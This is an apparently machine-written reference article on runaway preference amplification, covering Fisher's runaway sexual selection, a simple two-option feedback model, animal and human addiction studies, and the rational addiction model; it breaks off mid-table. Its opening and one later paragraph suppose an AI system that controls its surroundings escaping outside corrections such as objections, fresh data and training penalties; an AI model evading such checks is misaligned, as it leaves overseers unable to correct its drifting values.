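# Runaway preference amplification: what keeps an agent's values broad, and what happens when it is removed

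## How a preference can reinforce itself, and what holds it back

Runaway preference amplification is a process in which acting on a preference strengthens it relative to an agent's other preferences, so the agent acts on it even more, until the others have little influence left. Addiction is the familiar suspected case in humans. Newer suspected cases are recommendation feeds and AI systems that learn from their own output. The underlying question is whether an AI system that can arrange its surroundings to suit itself would keep a broad set of values. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have worried since 2008 that nothing would correct such a system if its values went wrong. A person who cares mostly about chess still has to eat, earn a living and spend time with relatives who have other interests, but an AI with enough control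 over its circumstances might face no such outside demands.

A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another when both are available. A value is a preference that an agent holds for its own sake and across many situations, so a concern for honesty is a value but a taste for coffee is only a preference. Breadth is how evenly an agent's choices, outputs or values spread over the available options. A restoring force is anything that pushes a narrowing set of preferences or behaviours back towards its earlier breadth. Environmental pushback is a restoring force that comes from outside the agent, such as a loss, a failure, a rival reward, someone's objection or new data. The phrase "preference amplification" comes from research on recommender systems, the software that picks what a feed shows next.

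Four things can narrow, and they are easy to confuse: an agent's exposure (what reaches it), its behaviour (what it does), its outputs (what it produces, such as a language model's text) and its values (what it would go on pursuing if every option were open). A viewer whose streaming service shows her only crime dramas has narrow exposure, and if she watches them her behaviour is narrow too, but she may switch to comedies as soon as someone offers her one. Only the narrowing of values is a concern here. Nobody can observe values directly, so researchers infer them from the other three, often unreliably. The inference is most reliable when someone makes the old options easily available again and the agent still doesn't choose them.

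### Fisher's runaway selection

The first theory of a preference that grows until something checks it came from evolutionary biology. Darwin explained the peacock's train and similar ornaments by the mating preferences of females, which he attributed to an aesthetic sense in the higher animals. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, treated the preference itself as something that evolves, in a short 1915 paper and a 1930 book.

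Fisher's loop starts with a useful trait. Suppose males with slightly longer tails survive slightly better. In 1915 Fisher suggested, in a passage that *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* quotes at length, that females notice conspicuous features of this kind, and that natural selection then builds up an inborn preference for them. Females who prefer long tails have sons who do a little better than average. Once enough females share the preference, a long tail also helps a male win mates. From then on, a choosy female benefits from having attractive sons, even after tails have grown past the length that helps anyone survive. Her sons tend to inherit the tail and her daughters the preference, so the genes for both are inherited together and each round of choosing makes both more common. Fisher reckoned that without any check, the speed of the process would be proportional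 to the development already reached, which is exponential growth.

In *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection*, Veller, Muralidhar and Haig (2020) explain the process by following a single gene. A gene that makes females choose ornamented males raises those males' mating success. Ornamented males carry the gene more often than chance would suggest, because many of them had a choosy mother and an ornamented father. The gene therefore spreads through the choices it causes, but only if it is common enough to begin with. In one set of simulations, the ornament cut survival by 20% in males with two copies of the ornament gene. When the choosy version of the preference gene began at a frequency of 25%, ornament and preference both became more common. When it began at 15%, both declined because too few females preferred the ornament to make up for the males' lower survival.

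In the same simulations, the preference could also stop growing for a reason unrelated to survival. Without new mutations, the ornament soon spread to every male, and choosiness made no difference once there were no plain males left to reject. When mutation kept producing plain males, the preference could spread to the whole population. New variety therefore sustained the runaway here, although it is usually treated in this subject as a remedy for narrowing.

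Fisher argued that natural selection eventually stops the process. At some length, the tail harms a male's survival enough to cancel its mating advantage, so the tail stops lengthening and the preference stops strengthening. If long tails kill enough males before the breeding season, females also have fewer males to choose among, which weakens the sexual selection driving the process. Fisher expected one of these checks to take effect quickly, leaving most living species stable after a sudden spurt of change. Such a check stops the preference at an exaggerated level but does not return it to where it began.

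All of this was argument in words until 1981, when the evolutionary geneticist Russell Lande gave it a formal version. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, set out his equations. Let *s* be the net force of selection on the average ornament, with mating success pulling one way and survival the other. Let *G* be the heritable variation in the ornament, and *B* the genetic covariance between ornament and preference, a measure of how far the genes for the two go together. Then in each generation:

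change in average ornament = ½ *G* *s*

change in average preference = ½ *B* *s*

Selection does not act on the preference directly. The preference changes because its genes tend to be inherited with the ornament's, and it changes by *B*/*G* units for every unit of change in the ornament. The ornament's effects on mating success and survival balance (*s* = 0) along a line of combinations of ornament and preference. A population near that line approaches it ever more slowly if *B*/*G* is below a threshold, α + ε, whose two parts describe the strength of survival selection and the type and strength of the mating preference. If *B*/*G* is above the threshold, the population moves away from the line ever faster, roughly because each change in the ornament raises the preference by more than the added harm to survival can offset, which makes the next change larger.

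The loop is therefore present in both cases but produces a runaway in only one. Mead and Arnold suspect that the stable case is more common in nature because it requires less extreme genetic values.

Lande also assumed that choosing puts the female at no disadvantage, and much depends on this. The simulation in *Evolution of female multiple mating* gave neither preference nor display any disadvantage, and the two rose together until they hit the numerical ceiling the researchers had set. If choosing does carry a disadvantage, such as lost time, exposure to predators or fewer offspring, the line of resting points can collapse to a single point, which sometimes means no exaggerated ornament and no preference. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies*, from August 2026, cites theoretical work in which even small disadvantages easily undo the runaway. Mead and Arnold point to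 other models in which the runaway survives them, so they are a strong check on it but not a guaranteed one.

Fisher's loop is mathematically sound, then, but the evidence that it shaped real animals is patchy. The standard version depends on a genetic link between taste and trait. This link forms readily in simulations, and *Assortative Mating Is a Natural Consequence of Heritable Variation in Preferences* obtained it from preferential mating alone, with no other selection. It is harder to find in living populations. The meta-analysis *The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection* (2014) found significant positive correlations in fewer than 20% of the species studied, and an overall correlation only slightly above zero. *The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix* (Roff, 2025) cites a higher estimate, in which 63% of 43 studies detected some covariance, but those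 correlations are also small, from about 0.05 to 0.21.

Roff also tested the loop in an experiment on sand crickets. Females in some lines mated with whichever of two males they had visited more often, and females in the other lines got a male at random. Females strongly favoured males that spent more time calling, so calling time should have risen over the generations in the lines where females chose. It had not changed by the eleventh generation, although volume, chirp rate and some other parts of the song had. Roff explains this with simulations in which selection on other, genetically linked parts of the song pushed calling time down about as hard as female choice pushed it up. In the lines where mating was random, a female's preference had no effect on who fathered her offspring, and the preference weakened, as one would predict if that effect had been helping to maintain it.

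Even the evidence from peacocks is disputed. *Explaining sex*, a critique of sexual selection from December 2025, cites fieldwork that found no sign of peahens preferring more elaborate trains, and notes that the studies in favour come mostly from the United Kingdom. On the other side, *Ornaments evolve faster than weapons* (Dashtbali, Hutton-Adams and colleagues, 2026) compared rates of evolution across various groups of animals. It found that ornaments, which depend on the tastes of the other sex, generally change faster than weapons, which males use on one another. This fits the idea that preferences speed up evolution, but in the paper's model female taste drifts at random and the ornament follows it, which can happen without any runaway.

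### A two-option model

Fisher's loop runs through sons and daughters over many generations. An agent that learns from its own choices needs no genes, and a far simpler model is enough to show a loop and an outside pull working against each other. (The model is this reference's own illustration. It describes no particular animal or AI system.)

An agent divides its choices between two options, with a share *p* going to the first and 1 − *p* to the second. Each step has two parts. First, raise both shares to the power 1 + *g* and rescale them so that they again add up to 1. When *g* is above zero this enlarges whichever share is already larger, so *g* measures how strongly the preference reinforces itself. Second, mix the result with a fixed 50/50 distribution from outside the agent, and give that outside distribution a weight *a*. In one line:

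new *p* = (1 − *a*) × *p*^(1+*g*) / [*p*^(1+*g*) + (1 − *p*)^(1+*g*)] + *a*/2

Now suppose the split is nearly even, so that *p* is one half plus a small deviation. The first part of the step multiplies the deviation by 1 + *g*. (It multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between the shares by exactly that factor, and near an even split the logarithm is proportional to the deviation.) The mixing then multiplies the deviation by 1 − *a*. Over a whole step it changes by the factor (1 − *a*)(1 + *g*), and the even split is stable when that product is below 1, which works out as

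*a* > *g*/(1 + *g*)

With *g* = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.091. One part in eleven has to come from outside.

The effective number of options measures breadth. It is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where the sum runs over all the options. It equals the number of equally used options that would give the same entropy, so it is 2 for a 50/50 split and 1 when the agent uses only one option. A 55/45 split has an effective number of 1.99, close to the maximum of 2 for two options. The table follows the agent from that split with *g* = 0.1 and no outside influence (*a* = 0).

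| Step | Share of the leading option | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 1.99 |
| 10 | 63% | 1.94 |
| 20 | 79% | 1.66 |
| 30 | 97% | 1.14 |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

Someone who checked the agent after ten steps would find its values about as broad as before, even though the process that eventually concentrates them almost completely had been running at full strength from the start.

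With *a* = 0.2, well above the threshold, the same 55/45 start moves back toward an even split, and the leader's share falls to about 50.4% in 20 steps. When *a* is between zero and the threshold, the agent narrows partially, drifting away from the even split and then settling. The leader settles at about 70% when *a* = 0.08 (effective number 1.84), about 88% when *a* = 0.05 (1.46), and about 97% when *a* = 0.02 (1.16). So an outside influence is worth having even when it is too weak to maintain an equal split.

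In the model, the leading option is no better than the other. It wins because it started ahead, and if the starting split had been 45/55, the other option would have won by the same margin. Biologists similarly say that the ornaments produced by Fisher's runaway selection can be quite arbitrary.

The most doubtful assumption is that the outside distribution stays fixed at 50/50. Suppose instead that it matches the agent's current shares, as the views of a circle of friends might if the agent picked them for agreeing with it. The factor on small deviations is then (1 − *a*)(1 + *g*) + *a* = 1 + (1 − *a*)*g*, which is above 1 whenever *a* is below 1, so the outside source slows the narrowing but never stops it. A source with its own bias would pull the agent towards that bias, which would help restore the agent's earlier breadth only if that breadth lay in the same direction.

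The model may also overstate how easily an agent recovers. With an *a* of 0.2, the agent from the last row of the table returns to an even split, because the outside distribution still contains the option it had almost stopped choosing. A real agent may have lost the skill or knowledge that option requires, in which case offering it again is not enough.

### Routes to narrowing, and what pushes back

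The model covers one way of losing breadth, and there are at least two others that end in similar-looking results.

- Feedback narrowing happens when each choice raises the chance of the same choice next time: a user clicks on a cooking video, the feed shows more cooking, and she clicks on more of it.
- Peak selection happens when an optimizer puts its weight on the highest-scoring option: if 55% of customers prefer the blue packaging, a firm that wants the most popular design prints every box in blue.
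- Sampling loss happens when rare options drop out of a finite sample that someone copies again and again: a word that makes up one in a thousand words of a text has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a thousand words, and a copy built only from that sample cannot bring it back.

The firm with the blue boxes went from 55/45 to 100/0 in a single step, without a feedback loop or any change in anybody's taste, so a narrow set of outputs seen once is poor evidence of runaway amplification. To show that feedback is causing the narrowing, a researcher has to follow the system over repeated rounds, and ideally cut the link between choice and consequence in some of them, as Roff did with the randomly mated crickets. The remedies also differ. Putting the lost word back into the sample repairs sampling loss, at least for that round, but showing the firm its old red boxes changes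 nothing as long as it still wants only the most popular design.

The restoring forces that recur in the research are of several kinds:

- Satiation, the fall in the value of more of something as one gets more of it. In the two-option model strong enough satiation would make *g* negative, and the larger share would shrink by itself.
- Costs and failures, such as the survival cost that stops Fisher's ornaments.
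- Rival rewards, which compete for the same time and effort.
- Other people's disagreement, from a raised eyebrow to a refusal to cooperate.
- Fresh data, meaning training data from the world or from people that the model did not produce or shape.
- A tie to the starting point. Developers who train a language model on human preferences begin from an existing model, the reference model, and usually add a KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), which is a charge for moving away from the reference model's distribution. Its strength goes by the letter β.

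An agent that controls its surroundings could escape many of these checks. It could avoid the downsides of its choices, associate only with those who agree with it and stop looking for news, and the KL penalty applies only during training. Satiation is different because it is part of the agent, as when a person's hunger fades after a meal. An AI system that maximizes a plain running total gets as much from the thousandth unit as from the first, unless its designers wrote diminishing returns into the objective.

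## Addiction experiments with and without alternatives, from 1954

Satiation can fail in living animals too. In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University in Montreal put electrodes into rats' brains to explore an area that controls sleep, according to an account by Olds reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*. One rat kept returning to the spot where it had received a current. They then gave rats control of the switch, and reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) that the animals pressed a lever repeatedly for the current alone.

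In the experiments described in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), a rat stood in a small box with one pedal, and each press sent a current through an electrode in its brain for at most half a second. With the current off, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the box's only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. With the electrode in the most effective places and the current on, they pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next pedal, and they tolerated stronger shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate for a meal.

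Whether rats became satiated depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, pressed the lever for stimulation for as long as they physically could. A rat with an electrode further forward, in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or the whole day.

The stories of rats starving themselves for brain stimulation come from experiments like the one in Routtenberg and Lindy's *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965). Their rats could press for food during only one hour a day, and could also press for stimulation during that hour. Some with hypothalamic electrodes spent the hour on stimulation and would have starved. The time limit matters a good deal, because when Valenstein and Beer (1964) made both available around the clock, rats stimulated themselves for weeks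 and still ate enough to keep up their weight.

Drugs had similar effects. A 1985 newspaper report, *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin*, describes an experiment in which Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise let rats inject themselves with unlimited cocaine or heroin. The rats on cocaine stopped grooming and lost up to 47% of their body weight, while those on heroin stayed well groomed and kept their weight. After 30 days, 90% of the cocaine group and 36% of the heroin group had died. Cocaine suppresses appetite, so the weight loss is not a clean measure of how much the rats preferred the drug to food.

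These animals had almost nothing else to do. *Is a Sweetened Water Solution More Reinforcing than Cocaine?*, a textbook page from Oxford University Press, points out that experiments that produce compulsive cocaine taking nearly always leave out any alternative reward. It credits Aigner and Balster (1978) with perhaps the first test of cocaine against another reward. Every 15 minutes, day and night, rhesus monkeys could choose an injection of cocaine or five grams of food. They chose cocaine almost every time, even as they grew hungrier, so the lack of an alternative can't fully explain compulsive cocaine taking. Aigner and Balster stopped the experiment after eight days to protect the monkeys' health.

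### Rat Park

*Rat Park Chronicle* (Alexander, Hadaway and Coambs, 1998) reports that laboratory rats in the 1970s typically lived alone in cages on steel racks, where they could not see or touch other rats. Bruce Alexander suspected that this isolation explained much of their drug taking. His group at Simon Fraser University in Vancouver built an enclosure of 8.8 square metres with sawdust, boxes, tubes and a climbing pole, and put males and females in it together.

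*Rat Park*, by Gage and Sumnall, shows that the three studies that followed were less dramatic than their reputation. The first (1978) compared 10 isolated rats with 22 in the enclosure. At the start, both groups drank water and almost no morphine solution. For the next 57 days, the researchers gave them only morphine solution to drink, except on four days when they could choose. The enclosure rats took in more morphine over this period than the isolated ones (18.6 mg per rat against 13.3 mg), but the isolated rats drank more of it on later days of free choice. The isolated females drank the most, and only two of them survived to the end.

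In the second study (1979), 36 rats with no history of morphine could choose between water and sweetened morphine. Housing made a difference only when the drink was very sweet and contained little morphine. In the third (1981), the researchers moved half the rats to the other kind of housing at 65 days of age. Rats living in the enclosure at the time of the test drank less morphine, wherever they had grown up. Of the three designs, this one bears most directly on the effect of restoring an environment.

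All three had a serious flaw. The researchers weighed the isolated rats' bottles but counted drops electronically in the enclosure, so an error in either method could have looked like an effect of housing. Gage and Sumnall also note that the groups were small, that the researchers made many comparisons, and that they didn't explain what happened to any pups.

A direct test did not reproduce the 1981 result. Petrie (1996), in *Environment Is Not the Most Important Variable in Determining Oral Morphine Consumption*, ran two experiments with ten males and ten females in each kind of housing. The first used a computer to weigh what each colony rat drank. The second used plain reservoirs, in case the equipment had distorted the result. The table gives the average amount of sweetened morphine solution drunk per day, in grams.

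| Morphine per ml | First experiment, isolated | First experiment, colony | Second experiment, isolated | Second experiment, colony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 mg | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 mg | 0.5 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 mg | 15.7 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 10.9 |
| 0.125 mg | 30.2 | 42.8 | 44.4 | 33.1 |

In the first experiment, the colony rats drank more at every strength, though only the difference at the highest strength was statistically significant. In the second, the isolated rats drank more at the three lower strengths, as Alexander would have predicted, but Petrie could not test those differences because nobody knew how much each colony rat had drunk. The gaps were also far smaller than in 1981, when isolated rats drank up to seven times as much as colony rats.

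The colony rats drank about as much as Alexander's had, but the isolated rats drank much less than his isolated rats had. Petrie suggested that this was because the supplier had replaced its breeding stock in November 1979, after Alexander's group had finished its experiment. Petrie also noticed that rats in all these studies drank more of the solution as its morphine content fell, and concluded that they were drinking it for the sugar.

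Other tests gave mixed results. Gage and Sumnall cite a 1976 experiment in which enriched housing made no difference to morphine drinking and increased cocaine drinking. *Influence of housing conditions on the acquisition of intravenous heroin and cocaine* (Bozarth, Murray and Wise, 1989) avoided the problem of taste by delivering drugs into a vein. By Gage and Sumnall's account, the isolated rats quickly learned to press for cocaine, while the group-housed rats did not do so consistently. *Have we reproduced Rat Park?* (Khoo, 2020) reviewed the literature and concluded that nobody had directly replicated the original studies, but that enriched housing reliably reduces opioid consumption and often reduces the use of other drugs. Genes, age, sex and the choice of drug all alter the effect.

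### Cocaine against sweet water

Changing a rat's housing alters many things at once. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir, Serre and colleagues at Bordeaux changed only one thing, by giving the rat a second working lever. The first lever delivered 0.25 mg of cocaine into a vein. The second gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats tried each lever twice to learn what it did, then made eight choices ten minutes apart, receiving only the reward they chose each time.

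On the first day the rats had no preference. By the second they favoured saccharin, and 94% of them ended up preferring it. Lenoir and colleagues then tried several ways to overturn the result:

- They raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the dose that causes convulsions, and the rats still chose saccharin.
- Cocaine took about six seconds to act, so they delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds. Its share of choices fell slightly, but it stayed ahead.
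- They raised the price of both rewards from two presses to eight, and the preference for saccharin grew stronger.
- They replaced the saccharin with plain water, and the rats preferred cocaine, which rules out thirst as the explanation.

A drug habit made little difference either. Twenty-four rats had learned to prefer the cocaine lever while the other lever gave nothing. When the other lever began to give saccharin, all but two of them stopped preferring cocaine within ten days. Another 11 rats had access to cocaine for six hours a day for about three weeks, and their daily intake rose from 7 mg to 26 mg, an escalation that researchers regard as a hallmark of addiction. None of them preferred cocaine once saccharin was available. Ten more rats spent an hour injecting cocaine immediately before each day's choices, and they too switched abruptly to the saccharin lever.

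The rats now mostly chose saccharin, but their choices were still uneven. They took cocaine about 16% of the time, which gives an effective number of about 1.5. Lenoir and colleagues suspect that intense sweetness is itself an abnormally strong reward, because rats and humans evolved where sugar was scarce, and that it can be addictive. The experiment shows that cocaine had not displaced one strong rival, but not whether a rat with a dozen ordinary pleasures would spread its time among them.

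The results from monkeys are harder to reconcile with this. In most of the monkey experiments the food was barely sweet, and in some the animals had to work ten times as hard for it as for cocaine. But Lenoir and colleagues acknowledge one experiment on equal terms in which every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a one-gram sugar pellet. Perhaps primates are more susceptible to cocaine, or perhaps a single pellet is too small a reward to compete with it. Other monkey experiments give some support to the second explanation, because a larger alternative reward made cocaine less attractive.

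The choice between two drugs also depends on the setting. In *Heroin versus cocaine* (2018), 26 rats lived in the chambers where they took the drugs, and 30 others entered identical chambers only for the drug sessions. The resident rats tended to choose heroin and the visitors cocaine, and their drug history did not explain the difference.

### Drugs against company

Sweet water is an unnaturally strong reward, so a critic could say that Lenoir and colleagues merely replaced one superstimulus with another. Contact with another rat is a more ordinary alternative. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues trained rats to press a lever for methamphetamine or heroin, then let them choose between the drug and a lever that opened a door to another rat. They overwhelmingly chose the other rat, regardless of their sex,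 the drug, its dose, the length of abstinence or how they scored for addiction-like behaviour. Some went back to the drug when the researchers delayed the social contact or paired it with a shock.

A 2025 paper, *What does a dollar mean to you?*, describes the same pattern in Venniro's later work with cocaine, where every rat chose social contact every time unless it was delayed or paired with punishment. Zernig, Kummer and Prast (2013), in *Dyadic Social Interaction as an Alternative Reward to Cocaine*, let rats choose between a compartment where they had received cocaine and one where they had met another rat. Four 15-minute meetings were enough to reverse a preference for the cocaine side.

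The newest of these experiments, reported in *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (April 2026), tested relapse in rats. The rats spent ten days learning to inject themselves with cocaine or heroin by poking their noses into a hole. In a relapse test after a period without the drug, contact with young rats suppressed their drug seeking. The researchers also identified brain cells that become active during social contact. Rats worked to switch these cells on, much as Olds's rats had worked for the current. Direct brain stimulation and social contact evidently share some of the same brain mechanisms.

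Company can also increase drug taking. *Is It Possible to Shift from Down to Top Rank?*, a 2021 review, cites experiments on pairs of rats in which an animal took more cocaine if its partner had cocaine too, and less if the partner had none. In *Social Contact Reinforces Cocaine Self-Administration in Young Adult Male Rats* (2021), a single response brought both cocaine and access to a partner, and the contact strengthened the drug taking. *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* reports that bullying and isolation generally increase later drug use, and *The Double Facets of Social Behavior in Drug Addiction* (El Rawas and Venniro, 2022) adds peer pressure. A second reward thus limits a preference when the animal has to give up one to get the other, but strengthens it when the two arrive together.

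### Punishment and the persistent minority

In the choice experiments, a rat that gives up cocaine gets something better, whereas punishment experiments test whether a penalty alone will make it stop taking the drug. Véronique Deroche-Gamonet, David Belin and Pier Vincenzo Piazza (2004) let rats take cocaine for about three months, then tested whether they kept trying to get it when a signal showed none was available, how hard they would work for a dose, and whether they kept taking it when it came with a foot shock. Only 17% of the rats scored high on all three measures.

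Yann Pelloux, Barry Everitt and Anthony Dickinson (2007) varied how long rats had been taking cocaine. The rats pressed one lever for the chance to press a second, which delivered the cocaine, and on about half the attempts the first lever gave them a shock. Rats with a short history of cocaine use all cut back. Most of those with a long history also cut back, but about a fifth kept pressing. This is better evidence for runaway amplification than the starving monkeys are, because the persistence appeared only after long use. It also appeared in only some of the animals, although all had been through the same procedure.

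An animal may keep working for a reward despite punishment even if the reward has not become more attractive. Philip Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Gavan McNally and colleagues (2019) studied rats that pressed a lever for food and sometimes received shocks for it. The rats that failed to stop feared the shock as much as the others did and wanted the food no more, but they had not learned that their pressing caused the shock. Pushback from the environment can therefore fail because the agent does not connect it with its own actions.

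A similar minority appears in choice tests. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010), most rats gave up cocaine for a sweet drink, but up to about 15% of those with the heaviest past use kept taking it, even when they were hungry and the drink contained real sugar. A 2025 review, *Sweet-liking and sugar supplementation as innovative components in substance use disorder treatment*, cites a similar finding for alcohol, in which a minority of ordinary rats with a certain set of traits preferred to keep drinking alcohol when something sweet was available.

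### Heroin users after Vietnam

No one could ethically run Rat Park on people, but the US Army unintentionally ran something close to it during the Vietnam War. In 1971 two congressmen reported that 10–15% of servicemen in Vietnam were addicted to heroin, and the Nixon administration began testing soldiers' urine before they flew home. Those who tested positive had to stay about two more weeks to detoxify. The government also commissioned the sociologist Lee Robins to find out what happened to them.

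Robins and her colleagues drew a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned in September 1971 and a second sample of 450 who had tested positive. They interviewed 95% of the men 8 to 12 months after their return and collected urine samples from 92%. *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) reports that 34% of the random sample had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had taken opiates heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms lasting two days or more. After their return, 10% used heroin at least once, but just under 1% became addicted again.

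These are percentages of all the veterans, though popular accounts often treat them as percentages of the addicted. If every man who became re-addicted was among the 20% who had been addicted before, about one in twenty of those men relapsed into addiction in the first year. Over three years, 5% of the veterans were addicted at some point, which by the same reasoning is at most one in four of the previously addicted men. These rates are still far lower than doctors were used to, since over 90% of heroin users treated in the United States relapsed within a year.

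Heroin was weaker, more expensive and less socially acceptable when the men came home. In Vietnam it was about 90% pure and cost around $6 a day, so soldiers could smoke it. A street bag in the United States cost $20 and was less than 10% pure, which made injection the only efficient way to take it, and few veterans wanted to inject. Most said they could easily find heroin, but they stayed away from it because they feared addiction, illness or arrest, and because family and friends strongly disapproved. Hall and Weier also point out that cannabis and alcohol did not become harder to get or less acceptable. Cannabis use continued at similar rates, and heavy drinking increased among the men who had used heroin.

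More than the alternatives changed in this study. Unlike typical street addicts, few of the users had taken heroin daily or injected it, and most had used it for less than a year. The men who became re-addicted were more likely to have used opiates before the war and to have injected in Vietnam. The very few who sought treatment relapsed about as often as other patients. The study is therefore good evidence that a change of setting can end many short, mostly smoked habits, but much weaker evidence about long ones.

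### Remission, and the disease model's reply

Robins already had some evidence that heroin users recover. *Natural Recovery from Heroin Addiction* cites her 1967 study, in which only four of the 22 people who reported a past heroin addiction had used the drug in the previous year. Those who had never had treatment were doing about as well as those who had.

Large surveys later showed the same tendency. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) analysed interviews with about 43,000 American adults. They estimated that 99% of those who had ever been dependent on cocaine would stop meeting the criteria for dependence at some point in their lives, compared with 91% for alcohol and 84% for nicotine. Half no longer met the criteria after about five years for cocaine, 14 for alcohol and 26 for nicotine.

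The psychologist Gene Heyman built on data like these in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) and in *Quitting Drugs* (2013). He argues that most people who become dependent on illegal drugs stop by around the age of 30, usually without treatment and for ordinary reasons such as money, the law, and the respect of their families. He also found that about the same proportion of those still dependent stopped each year. Half of cocaine users stopped within five years, which would be about 13% a year. If every year of use made stopping harder for everyone, the proportion should fall. Heyman concludes that addiction remains a choice, though a bad one, and that it responds to consequences and alternatives.

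Defenders of the view that addiction is a brain disease accept much of the data but disagree about what it shows. In *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, Markus Heilig and colleagues (2021) point out that survey criteria include many people with mild problems, whose recovery is weak evidence about severe addiction. Household surveys also tend to miss people who are in prison, homeless or dead, and people who stopped years ago may misremember how bad their problems were. On this view, the important group in both people and rats is the minority that keeps relapsing.

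Clinics have the opposite bias because they see the patients who could not stop alone. A doctor who meets only them will think recovery is rarer than it is. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* makes the same criticism of the idea that cocaine beats every natural reward, which rests largely on reports from current and former addicts. Both criticisms are right, and together they suggest that the average recovery rate matters less than the variation around it, because a population in which most people stop within a few years can include some who will not stop for decades.

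Defenders of the disease model can also object that the choice tests make alternatives easier to get than they are for people. A rat in these tests can get a good alternative within seconds, several times a day, by pressing a lever a few times. For a person, the alternatives to a drug are things like a job or a marriage, which take months to build and can fail. Venniro's rats returned to the drug when social contact was delayed, so even in rats, delayed rewards compete weakly with drugs.

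### Payment for abstinence

Contingency management offers patients a prompt alternative to the drug. The clinic gives them a reward, usually a voucher or a prize draw, each time a urine test shows no drug. Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) gave 40 people dependent on cocaine the same counselling and added vouchers for half of them. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% of the others. The longest period of continuous abstinence averaged about 12 weeks with vouchers and 6 without.

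The effect held in ordinary clinics, though it was smaller. Nancy Petry and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 415 users of cocaine or methamphetamine to usual care with or without prize draws. About 19% of those offered prizes stayed abstinent for the full 12 weeks, compared with 5% of the rest. So a modest, prompt reward changed drug use among people who had already sought help, the group clinicians regard as hardest to treat, though most of those offered prizes still did not stay abstinent throughout.

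It is less clear how much of the benefit lasts after the payments stop. Meagan Ginley and colleagues (2021) combined 23 trials that followed patients for up to a year afterwards and found a small lasting benefit, with the odds of abstinence about 1.2 times as high as with comparison treatments. *What does a dollar mean to you?* proposes adding rewards that patients value for their own sake, such as social ones, but describes the idea as hypothetical. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Lara Coughlin and colleagues (2025) matched 1,481 veterans who had received contingency management with similar veterans who had not. The treated group's risk of death over the following year was about 40% lower. The veterans were not randomly assigned to treatment, so some of the difference may reflect who was willing to take part.

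### What changing the options shows about cause

The clearest causal evidence comes from Lenoir's 24 rats that initially preferred the cocaine lever. Their drug history, chamber and dose stayed the same, and the only change was that the other lever began to deliver a reward. Their behaviour had been narrow because only the cocaine lever had been rewarded. An observer who saw them only before the change could easily have concluded that cocaine had taken over their values.

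The ten rats that took cocaine just before choosing returned to the cocaine lever every day during the hour when it was the only one, and left it every day when saccharin became available. Their appetite for the drug persisted, but they acted on it only when there was no alternative. The experiment therefore does not show that a lack of alternatives creates the appetite, or that supplying one removes it. An alternative that is available only at other times may have no effect. In *Exposure to sucrose during periods of withdrawal does not reduce cocaine-seeking behavior* (2016), rats had sugar water during the weeks without cocaine and sought the drug just as much afterwards. The paper mentions an earlier experiment in which a brief sweet taste immediately before the test did reduce drug-seeking. The outside influence in the two-option model also has an effect only while it is present.

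The rats that did not switch are the most important cases for theories of addiction, which try to explain why repeated use strengthens wanting. Narrowed values are a plausible explanation for this minority, most of which had a long history of use, but the rats that ignore a shock may instead have failed to learn what causes it.

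## Models of self-reinforcing desire, from 1988

Most of the animals and people in those experiments gave up the drug when something better was available, but a minority did not. A theory of addiction has to explain both groups. Four models describe the loop between use and desire precisely enough to test, and they disagree about what normally keeps it under control.

### Rational addiction

Two economists at the University of Chicago, Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, proposed that addicts have stable tastes and plan ahead. In their model, past use of a good builds up a stock, *S*. Each new unit of consumption, *c*, adds to the stock, which fades at a rate δ:

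change in *S* = *c* − δ*S*

The stock makes further use more attractive, and *q* measures how strongly. With a harmful good, the stock also damages health or earnings, and *h* measures how fast the damage mounts as the stock grows. A consumer who plans ahead treats future damage as part of the price, but discounts it at a rate σ. Using more today leads him to use more later if

(σ + 2δ) *q* > *h*

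Becker and Murphy call a good that meets this condition potentially addictive, and they think that jogging and religion meet it for some people. A runaway requires more. In units where each extra unit consumed at one time is worth one less than the unit before, the condition becomes

(σ + 2δ) *q* > *h* + δ(σ + δ)

The extra term reflects how the stock fades and how the consumer becomes satiated at any one time. If a good meets only the weaker condition, consumption returns to a steady level after a disturbance. If it meets the stronger one, the steady level becomes a tipping point, above which use grows and below which it falls to abstinence.

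In an illustrative case, σ = 0.4 and δ = 0.3 a year, *q* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.26. The left side is 0.5, which exceeds both 0.26 and 0.47, so there is a tipping point. If it is at a stock of 10, using 3 units a year exactly replaces what fades. Becker and Murphy's formulas then give the best plan for a person who starts slightly above the tipping point and for one who starts slightly below it.

| Year | Yearly use, starting stock of 11 | Yearly use, starting stock of 9 |
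|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
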